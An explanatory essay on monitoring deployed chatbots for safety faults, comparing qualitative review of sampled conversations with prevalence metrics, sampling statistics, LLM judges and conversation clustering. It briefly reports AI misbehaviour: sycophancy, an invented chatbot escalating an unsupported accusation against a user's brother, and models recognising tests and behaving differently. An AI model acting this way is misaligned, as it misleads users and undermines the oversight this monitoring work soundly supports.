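# Qualitative review of sampled conversations and quantitative safety metrics for deployed chatbots

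## Two ways of learning whether a released chatbot is safe

A chatbot is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models. These models learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, and their makers then train them further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. People ask chatbots for help with code and homework, and also with illnesses, debts and quarrels. Most of the replies are harmless, but a chatbot may agree with a delusion or encourage a user to do something rash.

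A company has two main ways to learn about safety faults in a chatbot it has released. One is *qualitative review*, in which people or AI models read real conversations and describe in words what happened and what was wrong, without a fixed list of faults to check for. The other is to compute a *safety metric*, a number produced by a fixed procedure, such as the share of conversations that contain a defined fault. Both use the log of *production traffic*, the real conversations that users have with the released chatbot.

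### What a log holds

The smallest unit in a log is the message, a single piece of text from the user or the chatbot. A turn is a user's message and the reply to it. A conversation is a series of turns in one thread, and one user may have hundreds of conversations.

Companies rarely show their chat logs to outsiders, but a public collection gives a fair idea of what they contain. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations that people held with OpenAI's models through a free website, after agreeing to let the researchers collect them. For each turn, the researchers stored the text, the time, the user's IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection) and some browser details, including the version and preferred languages. The site had no accounts, so they worked out which turns belonged together by matching the earlier text, the address and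 the browser details. Some addresses changed in the middle of a conversation, so they had to match those turns less strictly. They could only estimate the number of users by counting distinct IP addresses, of which there were 204,736. A company whose users sign in can link turns and count users more easily, though two people can still share an account.

Conversations in that collection averaged about two and a half turns. Well over half were a single question and answer, and under 4% went beyond ten turns. A fault that takes ten turns to develop can therefore appear in only a small part of such a log.

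The choice of unit also changes the numbers. *Prevalence* is the share of messages, conversations or users in which a defined problem occurs, and these shares can differ widely, so a prevalence figure is hard to interpret without its unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. The user figure can be higher because someone who sends a hundred messages in a week is counted as affected even if only one of them is alarming.

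### Why tests before release are not enough

Before releasing a chatbot, companies usually test it with *offline evaluations*, in which they run the model on a fixed set of prompts, away from live users, and score the replies. The prompts are often deliberately hard. For some of its mental-health evaluations, OpenAI picks examples that are likely to draw out a bad response, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent the model's performance in average traffic. These tests are useful for comparing models on difficult cases and for examining dangerous situations that are too rare to wait for in live use.

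Somebody has to think of the test prompts, which limits what they can catch. The same is true of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which introduces a tool for grouping real conversations by topic, notes that evaluations and red teaming both depend on knowing in advance what to look for. For example, a company that has never imagined its chatbot taking sides in a family quarrel will have no test for it.

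Even a good list of prompts leaves gaps. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again. They add that a controlled setting leaves out the countless ways real conversations unfold. Test prompts usually have fixed wording, whereas real users write their next message in reaction to the model's reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which can distort their behaviour.

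In an *A/B test*, the company gives two groups of users different versions of the chatbot and compares aggregate figures. Its great advantage over a prompt set is that it involves real people with real problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) (sycophancy is a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear) lists the figures the company looked at: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of usage. But these figures mostly measure whether people liked the replies and kept coming back, and people can like a reply that harms them. OpenAI also has experienced staff spend time talking with each new model before launch. This is closer to qualitative review, but the staff start the conversations themselves and are not typical users.

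Testing before release is still worthwhile because it can catch dangerous faults before they harm anyone, but some faults will first show up in the log of users' conversations.

### One conversation, two records

In an invented conversation of six turns, a woman writes that her brother has begun managing their mother's bank account and has not answered her last two messages. The chatbot sensibly replies that he may be busy and that she could ring him. She adds that he was slow to repay a loan some years ago, and the chatbot describes a pattern. In the third turn she mentions a form he wants their mother to sign at the bank, and the chatbot explains how the financial abuse of elderly people tends to begin. She wonders whether she is being unfair, and the chatbot tells her that abusers rely on this kind of doubt. In the fifth turn she asks why he won't answer, and the chatbot calls his silence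 a tactic. In the sixth it advises her to say nothing to him and start collecting evidence.

A reviewer who read the whole thing might write a note like this:

The user gives a few facts about her brother. Each has an innocent explanation, and the first reply offers one. No single reply is outrageous, but each later one treats the previous reply's guess as settled. The user supplies no new facts after the third turn, yet the replies keep sounding more certain. When she voices a doubt, the chatbot uses it against her brother. The final advice steers her away from the one person who could explain the form.

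In the note, the reviewer objects to certainty that the evidence did not support. The reviewer does not claim that the brother is innocent and has no idea whether he is, since the log contains only the sister's side and ends with her last message. He may well be robbing their mother, but the objection would hold even if he were.

Counting problems requires a *taxonomy*, a written list of problem types with rules for deciding what belongs to each. Suppose the company's taxonomy covers self-harm, threats of violence, sexual content and help with crime. The brother conversation fits none of these, so it adds to the total number of conversations but not to the number of faults, and it counts as a success. Suppose instead that the taxonomy has an entry for affirming an unsupported accusation against a third person. The conversation then gets one label and counts exactly as much as one in which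 the chatbot agreed, in passing, that somebody's boss was probably a crook. The label doesn't record the growing certainty, the doubt turned against the brother or the advice to keep quiet.

At large volumes, the labelling is usually done by an *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to label conversations. (LLM stands for large language model; some companies call the judge a grader.) The labels can depend on how much of the conversation the judge receives. A judge that received the six replies one at a time, without the preceding messages, might well pass them all. In May 2026, OpenAI made the related observation that in conversations involving self-harm or harm to others, the signals can be subtle and scattered across many messages. Giving the judge the full conversation helps, provided that the rule requires it to look for a drift.

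Quantitative metrics count faults that were defined before anyone opened the conversations, while qualitative review can also describe faults that nobody had defined. Either method can be carried out by a person or a language model. A language model can write a free description of what went wrong in a conversation, and a person with a checklist can work through five hundred conversations and report only a total.

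A company learns what is going wrong by reading conversations, which also give it a first idea of why. In the brother's case, the idea would be that the chatbot treats its own earlier guesses as evidence and tends toward whatever view the user already favors. Engineers can test this hypothesis by giving the model similar disputes with the facts varied. But the company can't tell from the note whether such conversations happen to one user in fifty or one in five million, or whether last month's update made them more common.

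A count can measure how common a fault is and whether it is becoming more common. Suppose a judge applies the same rule to 100,000 randomly chosen conversations each month and finds 30 cases in March and 60 in April. If the judge's mistakes have not changed, the company knows that the fault appears in a few of every 10,000 conversations and has become more common, but it does not know why. The cause could be a new version of the model, a new group of users, or an April holiday that brought many families together. To find out, someone has to read the 60 conversations.

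### What scale does to each method

Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. For the largest services this is a modest figure. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, and if each of them had just one conversation a week, that would already come to about 170 million a day. Suppose also that a certain fault occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000. Then:

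100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000 cases a day

That makes more than three and a half million cases a year, from a chatbot that gets it right 99.99% of the time.

A reviewer who reads 100 conversations picked at random from that day should expect to find 100 × 1/10,000, or 0.01, cases among them. Someone who read a fresh hundred every day would see the fault about once in a hundred days, and the rest of the time the product would seem free of it. Reading every conversation is impractical, because at three minutes each, a single day's traffic would take five million hours, or one working day for 625,000 full-time readers.

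A small sample is much better at catching common faults. If the chatbot went wrong in 1 conversation in 20, the same hundred conversations would contain about five cases, enough for a reviewer to notice the problem and begin describing its forms. A small sample can reveal a great deal about ordinary behaviour, including faults that nobody has named yet, but it is nearly useless for ruling out a rare disaster.

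An LLM judge can review a million conversations, in which a 1-in-10,000 fault should appear about 100 times. It can therefore find faults that a human reader would take months to encounter. But the judge also makes mistakes, and when true cases are this rare, its false alarms can outnumber them. It also finds only the faults its instructions describe. If a fault is rare and the instructions don't describe it, human readers and the judge can both miss it for a long time, and the company may first learn of it from a user's complaint or a newspaper.

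### From the log to a published number

When a company announces that some problem occurs in, say, 0.03% of conversations, the figure comes at the end of a series of steps. In practice companies go back and forth between them, but the logical order is this:

1. The company settles which conversations it could draw from at all, leaving out, for instance, those of users who have opted out. This set is the *sampling frame*. From it the company draws a *random sample*, in which chance picks the conversations with known probabilities, so that the sample can stand for the traffic it came from.
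2. Reviewers read some of the sample and describe what they find. One of them comes across the woman and her brother, then a similar case about a flatmate.
3. The company turns the description into an entry in the taxonomy, with a rule for borderline cases. Does it count if the user made the accusation first and the chatbot merely failed to object?
4. People or an LLM judge apply the rule to a much larger sample.
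5. The company compares some of those labels with careful human judgments, estimates how many cases the judge missed and how many it invented, and corrects the count.
6. It divides the corrected count by the number of messages, conversations or users, and decides whether to publish the result on its own or to fold it together with the results for other faults into a single score.

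## Drawing a random sample of conversations

A reviewer can find faults quickly in conversations that users complained about or rated thumbs-down, that journalists reported as embarrassing, or that automatic filters flagged because they looked dangerous. A batch from any of these sources will usually contain many more faults than a random sample of the same size. But it includes only conversations in which somebody noticed a problem or that triggered a filter an engineer had already built.

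### What ratings, reports and flags leave out

Users may even rate potentially harmful conversations more favourably than others. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's view of reality, make moral judgments on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. A man who fears that his neighbours are spying on him, for example, may be grateful to a chatbot that agrees. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, and many of those users expressed regret. A reviewer who reads only thumbs-down conversations will therefore see mostly the harm that users have recognised.

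Ratings also make trends hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with such a risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. Claude may have changed, or different people may have started giving ratings. They also suggest that if better models make fewer plain mistakes, users will complain about those mistakes less often, and every other problem will take up a larger share of the ratings without becoming more common.

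User reports have similar gaps. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimated what share of views on Pinterest, an image-sharing website, went to content that broke the site's rules. That share correlated only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports. People leave many harms unreported, and some don't report material they went looking for. A chatbot user who wants to hear that her brother is a thief is equally unlikely to complain when the chatbot agrees.

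Husain and Shankar (2025) warn software developers in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* that automatic flags miss problems their makers did not anticipate. (A trace is the logged record of one interaction.) Press coverage favours strange or funny conversations, so a long, dull one about a bank form would be unlikely to make the news. *RealHarm*, by Lejeune, Liu and colleagues, collects publicly reported chatbot failures. In its first entry, an Air India assistant wrote a rude poem about the airline's delays and lost luggage. Five of the first eight entries involve a Microsoft chatbot.

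In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, whether or not anybody noticed a problem. The sample therefore includes many conversations that went well, and faults that nobody has named appear in proportion to how common they are. The most recent conversations are not a random sample. A reviewer in London who opens the latest 200 on a Monday morning will see plenty of European office work and very little from California, where it is the middle of the night.

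### How many conversations reviewers need to read

Suppose that a fault occurs in a share *p* of all conversations. A single random conversation is free of it with probability 1 − *p*. If the draws are independent, *n* conversations are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A random sample of about 60 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one with a fault that occurs in 5% of conversations. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each can read that many in a day. Rarer faults require much larger samples. In a random sample of Claude conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076%. In these conversations, Claude might have confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one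 such case, a reviewer would need to read about 3,900 conversations, which would take over 300 hours, or about two months of full-time work.

| Share of conversations with the fault | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Reading time at five minutes each | Chance of seeing it in 200 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours | 87% |
| 0.076% | about 3,900 | about 330 hours | 14% |
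| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 2,500 hours | 2% |

The formula does not include the size of the service. As long as the sample is a small part of the traffic, a sample of 60 conversations works as well for a chatbot with a billion conversations as for one with a million.

Reviewers often face the reverse question. They have read *n* conversations without seeing a certain fault, and they want to know how common it could still be. The usual answer is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

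(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 clean conversations, the upper bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a fault could occur in 1.5 million of them, and a random sample of 200 would still miss it about one time in twenty.

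*How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025), a page on Husain's website, recommends reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review and mentions typical intervals of two to four weeks. By the formulas above, a batch of 100 will almost certainly include a fault that occurs in 5% of conversations, but it has only a 7% chance of including the fault that occurs in 0.076%. After a year of fortnightly batches, that chance rises to 86%.

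All of this assumes that reviewers recognise the fault when they see it. A single odd conversation can look like a fluke, so a more cautious calculation requires several cases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations. They assumed that the search would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Under those assumptions, they could expect to detect any kind that occurred in about 0.003% of conversations or more. The rule of three would have given a limit nearly seven times lower, because it requires only one case. They note that even a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

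### Targeted samples and how to correct for them

Random reading is a slow way to find rare faults, so reviewers also draw targeted samples. They might pick conversations that are unusually long, or in which the user keeps repeating a request or the user's mood gets worse. When Dobi and colleagues used risk scores from existing safety models to choose what to examine, the share of rule-breaking items in their samples rose by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the type of content. Husain and Shankar recommend targeted samples for rare failures but advise keeping some random traces in every batch.

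A targeted sample does not, by itself, show how common a fault is. If reviewers find a fault in 40 of 200 suspicious conversations, they know that about a fifth of the suspicious ones have it, but nothing about the rest of the traffic. They can estimate the overall rate only if every conversation had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

*Stratified sampling* is a simple way to arrange this. The company divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose that a filter sorts a million conversations into 20,000 that look suspicious and 980,000 that do not. Reviewers read 200 from the suspicious group and 800 from the other:

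| Group | Conversations | Read | Faults found | Each conversation read stands for | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 20,000 | 200 | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Other | 980,000 | 800 | 2 | 1,225 | 2,450 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 42 | | 6,450 |

The raw share of faults in the sample is 42 in 1,000, or 4.2%. This is far too high as an estimate for all traffic, because the reviewers deliberately oversampled suspicious conversations. Reweighting corrects for this by counting each fault once for every conversation it represents. The corrected estimate is 6,450 in a million, or about 0.65%. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have contained only six or seven faults, so the reviewers get six times as many examples and can still estimate the rate. More than a third of the faults are probably in conversations that the filter did not mark as suspicious, although that estimate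 rests on just two conversations. One more fault in the unsuspicious sample would have raised the estimated total by 1,225.

A poor filter can make the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because people make the final decision about every item in the sample, according to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which proposes this method for online platforms. If the filter in the example sorted conversations at random, both groups would have the same fault rate and the weighted total would still be right on average.

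Pinterest uses a finer version that gives each item its own selection probability. The probability rises with the item's views and its risk score, and a small added constant keeps it above zero even for items that look harmless. Dobi and colleagues used a simulation to test how strongly the sample should favour risky items. Favouring them moderately narrowed the margin of error by about 46% compared with ignoring the scores. Favouring them very strongly made the margin almost three times as wide as moderate favouring did, because each of the few low-risk items sampled represented an enormous number of others.

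### Drawing messages, conversations or users

Even a random sample can be wrong for the question if it draws the wrong unit, such as turns instead of conversations. Suppose that 90 of 100 conversations have one turn each and the other 10 have twenty. The 10 long conversations contain 200 of the 290 turns, or 69%, so a reviewer who draws turns at random will mostly review long conversations. Williams and colleagues drew turns at random and kept the earlier part of each conversation as context. This suited their aim of estimating how often a reply goes wrong.

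In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) drew about 1.1 million conversations for their main study and picked one message from each. This gives short conversations the same chance of selection as long ones.

Drawing conversations still favours frequent users, because somebody who starts 100 conversations a month has 100 times as many chances of selection as somebody who starts one. Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples from a smaller group of about 130,000 users. One represented users in proportion to how much they wrote, and the other included at most six messages from each user. A company that wants to know how many people have encountered a fault needs a sample closer to the second.

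Anthropic's appendix to *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) reports that the sample averaged no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any of the emotional categories examined. This is good evidence that a handful of people did not produce the results. But frequent users are still overrepresented, because they are much more likely to be in the sample, even if each appears only once.

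Reviewers who read single conversations also miss changes that build up over weeks. Suppose the woman who suspected her brother came back every evening for three weeks, and the chatbot sounded slightly more certain each time. A reviewer who drew one of those evenings might see nothing worse than a rather one-sided reply. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, and they acknowledge that they often could not tell whether users followed Claude's advice. To see such patterns, a company would have to sample users rather than conversations and read each person's conversations in order, which would expose far more of that person's private life.

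### Which conversations can enter the sample

A sample can represent only the conversations in its sampling frame, and real frames exclude many. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, and business plans. Williams and colleagues also excluded opted-out users, along with Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT does not keep in the user's history), conversations by OpenAI employees, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding tool), and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. They dropped every conversation with a file attached for technical reasons. Anthropic kept such conversations in its 2025 study but ignored the files, so a conversation about an attached contract could enter the sample without the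 contract.

Some of these gaps could matter a great deal for safety. Teenagers may be more vulnerable than adults, people may delete the conversations that upset them most, and a company that builds a companionship app on the API may attract lonely users. No larger sample from the same frame can fill such gaps. Suppose that a fault occurs in 0.1% of the conversations inside the frame and 0.5% of those outside it, and that 30% of all conversations are outside. The true rate is then:

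0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 0.5% = 0.22%

The company would measure a rate of 0.1%, less than half the true rate, no matter how many conversations it read. Reweighting can't correct this, because the missing conversations had no chance of being selected. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their rates as most representative of the filtered traffic.

### Who may read the conversations

Access rules also limit which conversations in the sampling frame employees can read. Under OpenAI's current policy for consumer services, a limited number of authorised staff and contractors may view users' content only to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve the models. A random search for unknown faults fits most naturally under improving the models, so it would normally exclude users who have opted out of that use. OpenAI monitors and logs every access.

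Anthropic's help page *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes similar limits for users who let the company use their conversations to improve Claude. Anthropic separates each conversation from the user's ID before any review and restricts access to a small number of staff involved in training. It does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, even if the user has agreed to share conversations.

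Both companies make exceptions to opt-outs, and these cover the kinds of conversation least like a random sample. If an opted-out ChatGPT user rates a reply, the whole conversation may become available for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic may still use conversations that its safety classifiers flag, for instance to enforce its rules or do safety research. The companies can therefore have rated or flagged conversations from people whose ordinary conversations they cannot sample.

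In large studies, researchers often avoid reading random conversations. Chatterji and colleagues used software to remove personal details and then had language models label the messages, so no one on the team saw a user's message. They checked the models' labels against human labels on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Sharma and colleagues had a language model summarise groups of similar conversations and did not look at any user's data without permission. During development, they found that the summaries did not always match the conversations.

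For its 2025 study, Anthropic had Claude label a random sample of nearly 4.5 million conversations. To check Claude's labels, three people read and labelled 100 private conversations, all of which users had agreed to share, for example by sending feedback or reporting a bug. These 100 were not randomly sampled, so if people tend to share unusual conversations, the reviewers' agreement with Claude may not hold for the rest.

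## Reading conversations and finding new problems

In qualitative review, the list of faults comes out of the reading.

### From notes to types of fault

The reviewer reads each conversation from beginning to end and describes in a sentence or two anything that went wrong. The note needs to be specific enough for a colleague to understand what happened and why it was wrong, such as "calls the brother's silence a tactic, when the user knows only that he hasn't answered two messages." A note like "takes the user's side" is too vague because it would fit thousands of conversations.

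Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, liken this to keeping a journal. They want an expert in the product's subject to do it, ideally one person with the final say. They suggest that beginners note only the first failure in each conversation, because an early mistake often causes later ones. That saves time when repairing software, but it could mislead a safety reviewer. In the brother conversation, the chatbot's first failure is a small leap from a slow loan repayment to a "pattern". The most dangerous failure comes four turns later, when the chatbot advises her to say nothing to him and collect evidence.

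Some reviewers also mark each conversation as a pass or a fail. *Multi-Turn Chat Evals*, a set of notes on a workplace assistant, describes a conversation in which the assistant asks an employee how working with a colleague went. The employee has no feedback, and the assistant cheerfully drops the subject. The conversation is marked as a fail, partly because the assistant didn't try to find out why the employee had no feedback. Without the written reason, the grade would be hard to understand, because nothing in the reply is rude or false.

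Next, the reviewer sorts the notes into types. The note about the brother might go with notes about a flatmate the chatbot called a thief and an ex-husband whose late payment it called financial control, under "treats a guess about an absent person as fact". A note about a cough that the chatbot diagnosed from two symptoms could join them under a broader type, "sounds more certain than the evidence allows", or stay separate. Broad types are easier to apply but can hide what needs fixing. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) warns that a language model sorting alone might file repeated complaints about "lag" under "performance issues", and the company would never learn that replies were slow.

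The reviewer then rereads the sample using the list of problem types, because they wrote their first notes before the list existed. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that does part of this work. A person writes the notes, and the tool updates the list and checks earlier conversations for each new pattern.

Rereading is a search for known targets, and people are poor at finding rare ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that when 10% of items were true cases, individual labellers missed an average of 51.1% of those cases. They missed a smaller share as true cases became more common. Pooling several people's judgments reduced most kinds of error but not missed cases, because the group usually misses a case when most of its members do.

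Rarity can also make people too quick to see a case, according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people spot cancerous blood cells. After forty harmless conversations, a reviewer might skim the next one, or might read something sinister into a harmless remark about a late train. Feedback on each answer can influence whether people miss cases or see too many, but chatbot reviewers seldom get any.

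### When to stop reading

Social researchers call the note-writing open coding and the grouping axial coding. Both belong to grounded theory, a method the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967 for building theories from interviews and observations. Their rule is to stop at *saturation*, which in chatbot review is the point where new conversations no longer add a type of fault or change an existing one.

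Glaser and Strauss expected researchers to deliberately seek out varied material before claiming saturation. Husain and Shankar have an AI agent do something similar. The agent picks a varied set from a pool of roughly 100 conversations, and once a person has annotated at least 30, it searches the rest for likely examples of the same failures. The person accepts or rejects its suggestions until nothing new turns up.

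At the end, the reviewer counts the failures of each type. The counts can help a team decide what to look into first, but they can't be used to estimate failure rates, because the agent did not pick the conversations at random.

Social researchers use the term "saturation" in different ways, and *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) identifies four. Some researchers stop when interviewees begin to repeat one another, for example, and others only when they have fully worked out each category of their theory. Whichever meaning they choose, they are using the material they have seen to predict what the rest would show. The paper describes one team that found no new themes after its tenth interview and did two more to make sure, though two are too few to rule out new themes with much confidence.

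A calculation shows how weak the evidence can be. Suppose that twenty types of fault remain undiscovered, each of them in 1 conversation in 1,000, and that the reviewer stops after 30 random conversations with nothing new. If the faults occur independently, the chance that none of the twenty appears in those 30 conversations is:

0.999^(20 × 30) = 0.999^600 ≈ 0.55

The reviewer is more likely than not to see none of the twenty types of problem and stop reading. Together, they would affect about 2% of conversations, or two million a day on the service with 100 million daily conversations.

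Interview studies often reach saturation quickly. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* mentions several in which 12 to 16 interviews were enough, but explains that small samples bring out only the most common themes. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, simulated 1,100 populations, each with 5,000 sources of information, and calculated how many sources a researcher must examine for a 95% chance of finding every theme at least once. The rarity of the themes mattered more than their number. When there were 101 themes, which on average appeared in fewer than a tenth of the sources, random sampling generally took more than 1,000 sources.

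In the simulation, a researcher who examined only sources with something new to offer needed about 46. That count excludes the sources the researcher passed over. An interviewer can sometimes ask beforehand whether a meeting will be worthwhile, but a person or a model has to read a chatbot conversation to find out whether it contains anything new.

The number of types seen only once gives a better idea of how much is still missing. By an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, the expected number of new types in the next random conversation is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of conversations read. If a reviewer has read 100 conversations and five types have appeared in only one each, the estimate is 5/100, or about one new type in every 20 further conversations. If every type has appeared at least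 twice, the estimate falls to zero. Saturation is a sensible reason to stop reading, although faults too rare to show up in a hundred conversations may remain.

### How reading changes the reader's standard

People who grade many replies also change their minds about what counts as a bad one. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine practitioners who build software on language models. The practitioners used a tool for writing automatic tests. In the standard task, a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the model's answers, but they also discovered their criteria through grading.

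Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across kinds of bad output they had not expected. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them had failed any answer in which the model picked out an item that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer that seemed fine, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

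The study was small, with nine people spending at most 40 minutes each, and its model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is long out of date. Later work has found criteria drift in other settings. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay people and five language models to write criteria for judging answers about diet or algebra. They wrote criteria first from the question alone and then after seeing three answers. The criteria changed between the two stages. The experts added criteria in response to errors in the answers and the lay people in response to gaps, but the models did neither.

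In the second stage, all the groups also converged on features that the answers happened to contain. Szymanski and colleagues see a risk of overfitting, where flawed answers shape the criteria used to judge them, especially if models write those criteria alone.

Drift can therefore make a reviewer's criteria better or worse. A reviewer who adds a criterion after finding a new fault has learned something. The two who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. A safety reviewer who reads thirty flattering replies in a morning could likewise get used to flattery and judge the next one too leniently.

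Having people grade the same thing twice can reveal such a change. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes an experiment in which scientists rated research ideas in two rounds, with one idea unchanged between them. Any change in that idea's ratings had to come from the scientists, so the researchers could use it to correct the ratings of the other ideas. A chatbot company could include a few of last quarter's conversations in each new batch for the same purpose.

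Shankar and colleagues doubt that grading criteria ever settle completely, and they compare graders to courts, where new cases keep forcing judges to think again. Changing criteria are fine for a reviewer who is looking for faults, but they make it hard to compare March's results with April's, because a change in the standard can look exactly like a change in the chatbot.

### Having a model do the reading

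Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to find patterns in far more conversations than people could read, and to do so without showing researchers the conversations themselves. Sharma and colleagues used it for the summaries in their study. The system works in stages:

1. Researchers write questions, called facets, such as "What task is the user working on?" Claude answers each question for every conversation in the sample, leaving out private details. Ordinary software handles simple facets such as the number of turns.
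2. For an open-ended question, another model turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A procedure called *k-means* sorts the embeddings into groups, or clusters.
4. Claude looks at examples from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
5. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a model removes any whose summary still contains private information.
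6. The system arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy, so that a researcher can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

The *k* in k-means is the number of clusters, which somebody has to choose in advance. The procedure starts with *k* centres and assigns every embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

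Σ ‖*x* − *c*(*x*)‖²

Here *x* is the embedding of one answer, *c*(*x*) is the centre of its cluster, and the sum runs over all the answers. Tighter clusters score better, whether or not each one corresponds to a single kind of behaviour.

In Anthropic's main test, the system sorted 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were known in advance. It placed 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In 2024, Anthropic estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations, far less than human review would cost.

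Clusters can also reveal problems that aren't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, but together they were a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. For such safety investigations, Anthropic does not apply its minimum cluster sizes, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

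Anthropic has also used clusters to check its automatic safety filters. The filters had wrongly flagged combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with CVs, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Clustering can still miss rare faults. A fault that occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000 should appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000. If the minimum cluster size were 50, those 25 conversations could not form their own cluster, however alarming they were. Anthropic says the system is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

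### Outside researchers and conversations they could not read

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies with this system. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary Claude chats, and METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The partners received only cluster descriptions and totals, and they were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic.

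In early results, the Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The Oxford group found that users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. METR's preliminary figures suggest that newer models save programmers more time than older ones.

All of this depends on Claude's answers to the researchers' questions, and a badly worded question can put conversations in categories that misrepresent them. Such mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Anthropic's own teams deal with this by rewriting their questions many times over several weeks, but the partners could not do so because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

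Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection of conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. But people use WildChat more casually than they use Claude, and some questions that had worked there gave misleading categories on the real traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had made them unreliable.

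METR had a better check for one of its measurements. It asked Claude to estimate how long programming tasks would take, and the estimates correlated with the known times from an earlier study of developers. Few questions about a chatbot's behaviour have known answers that allow this kind of check.

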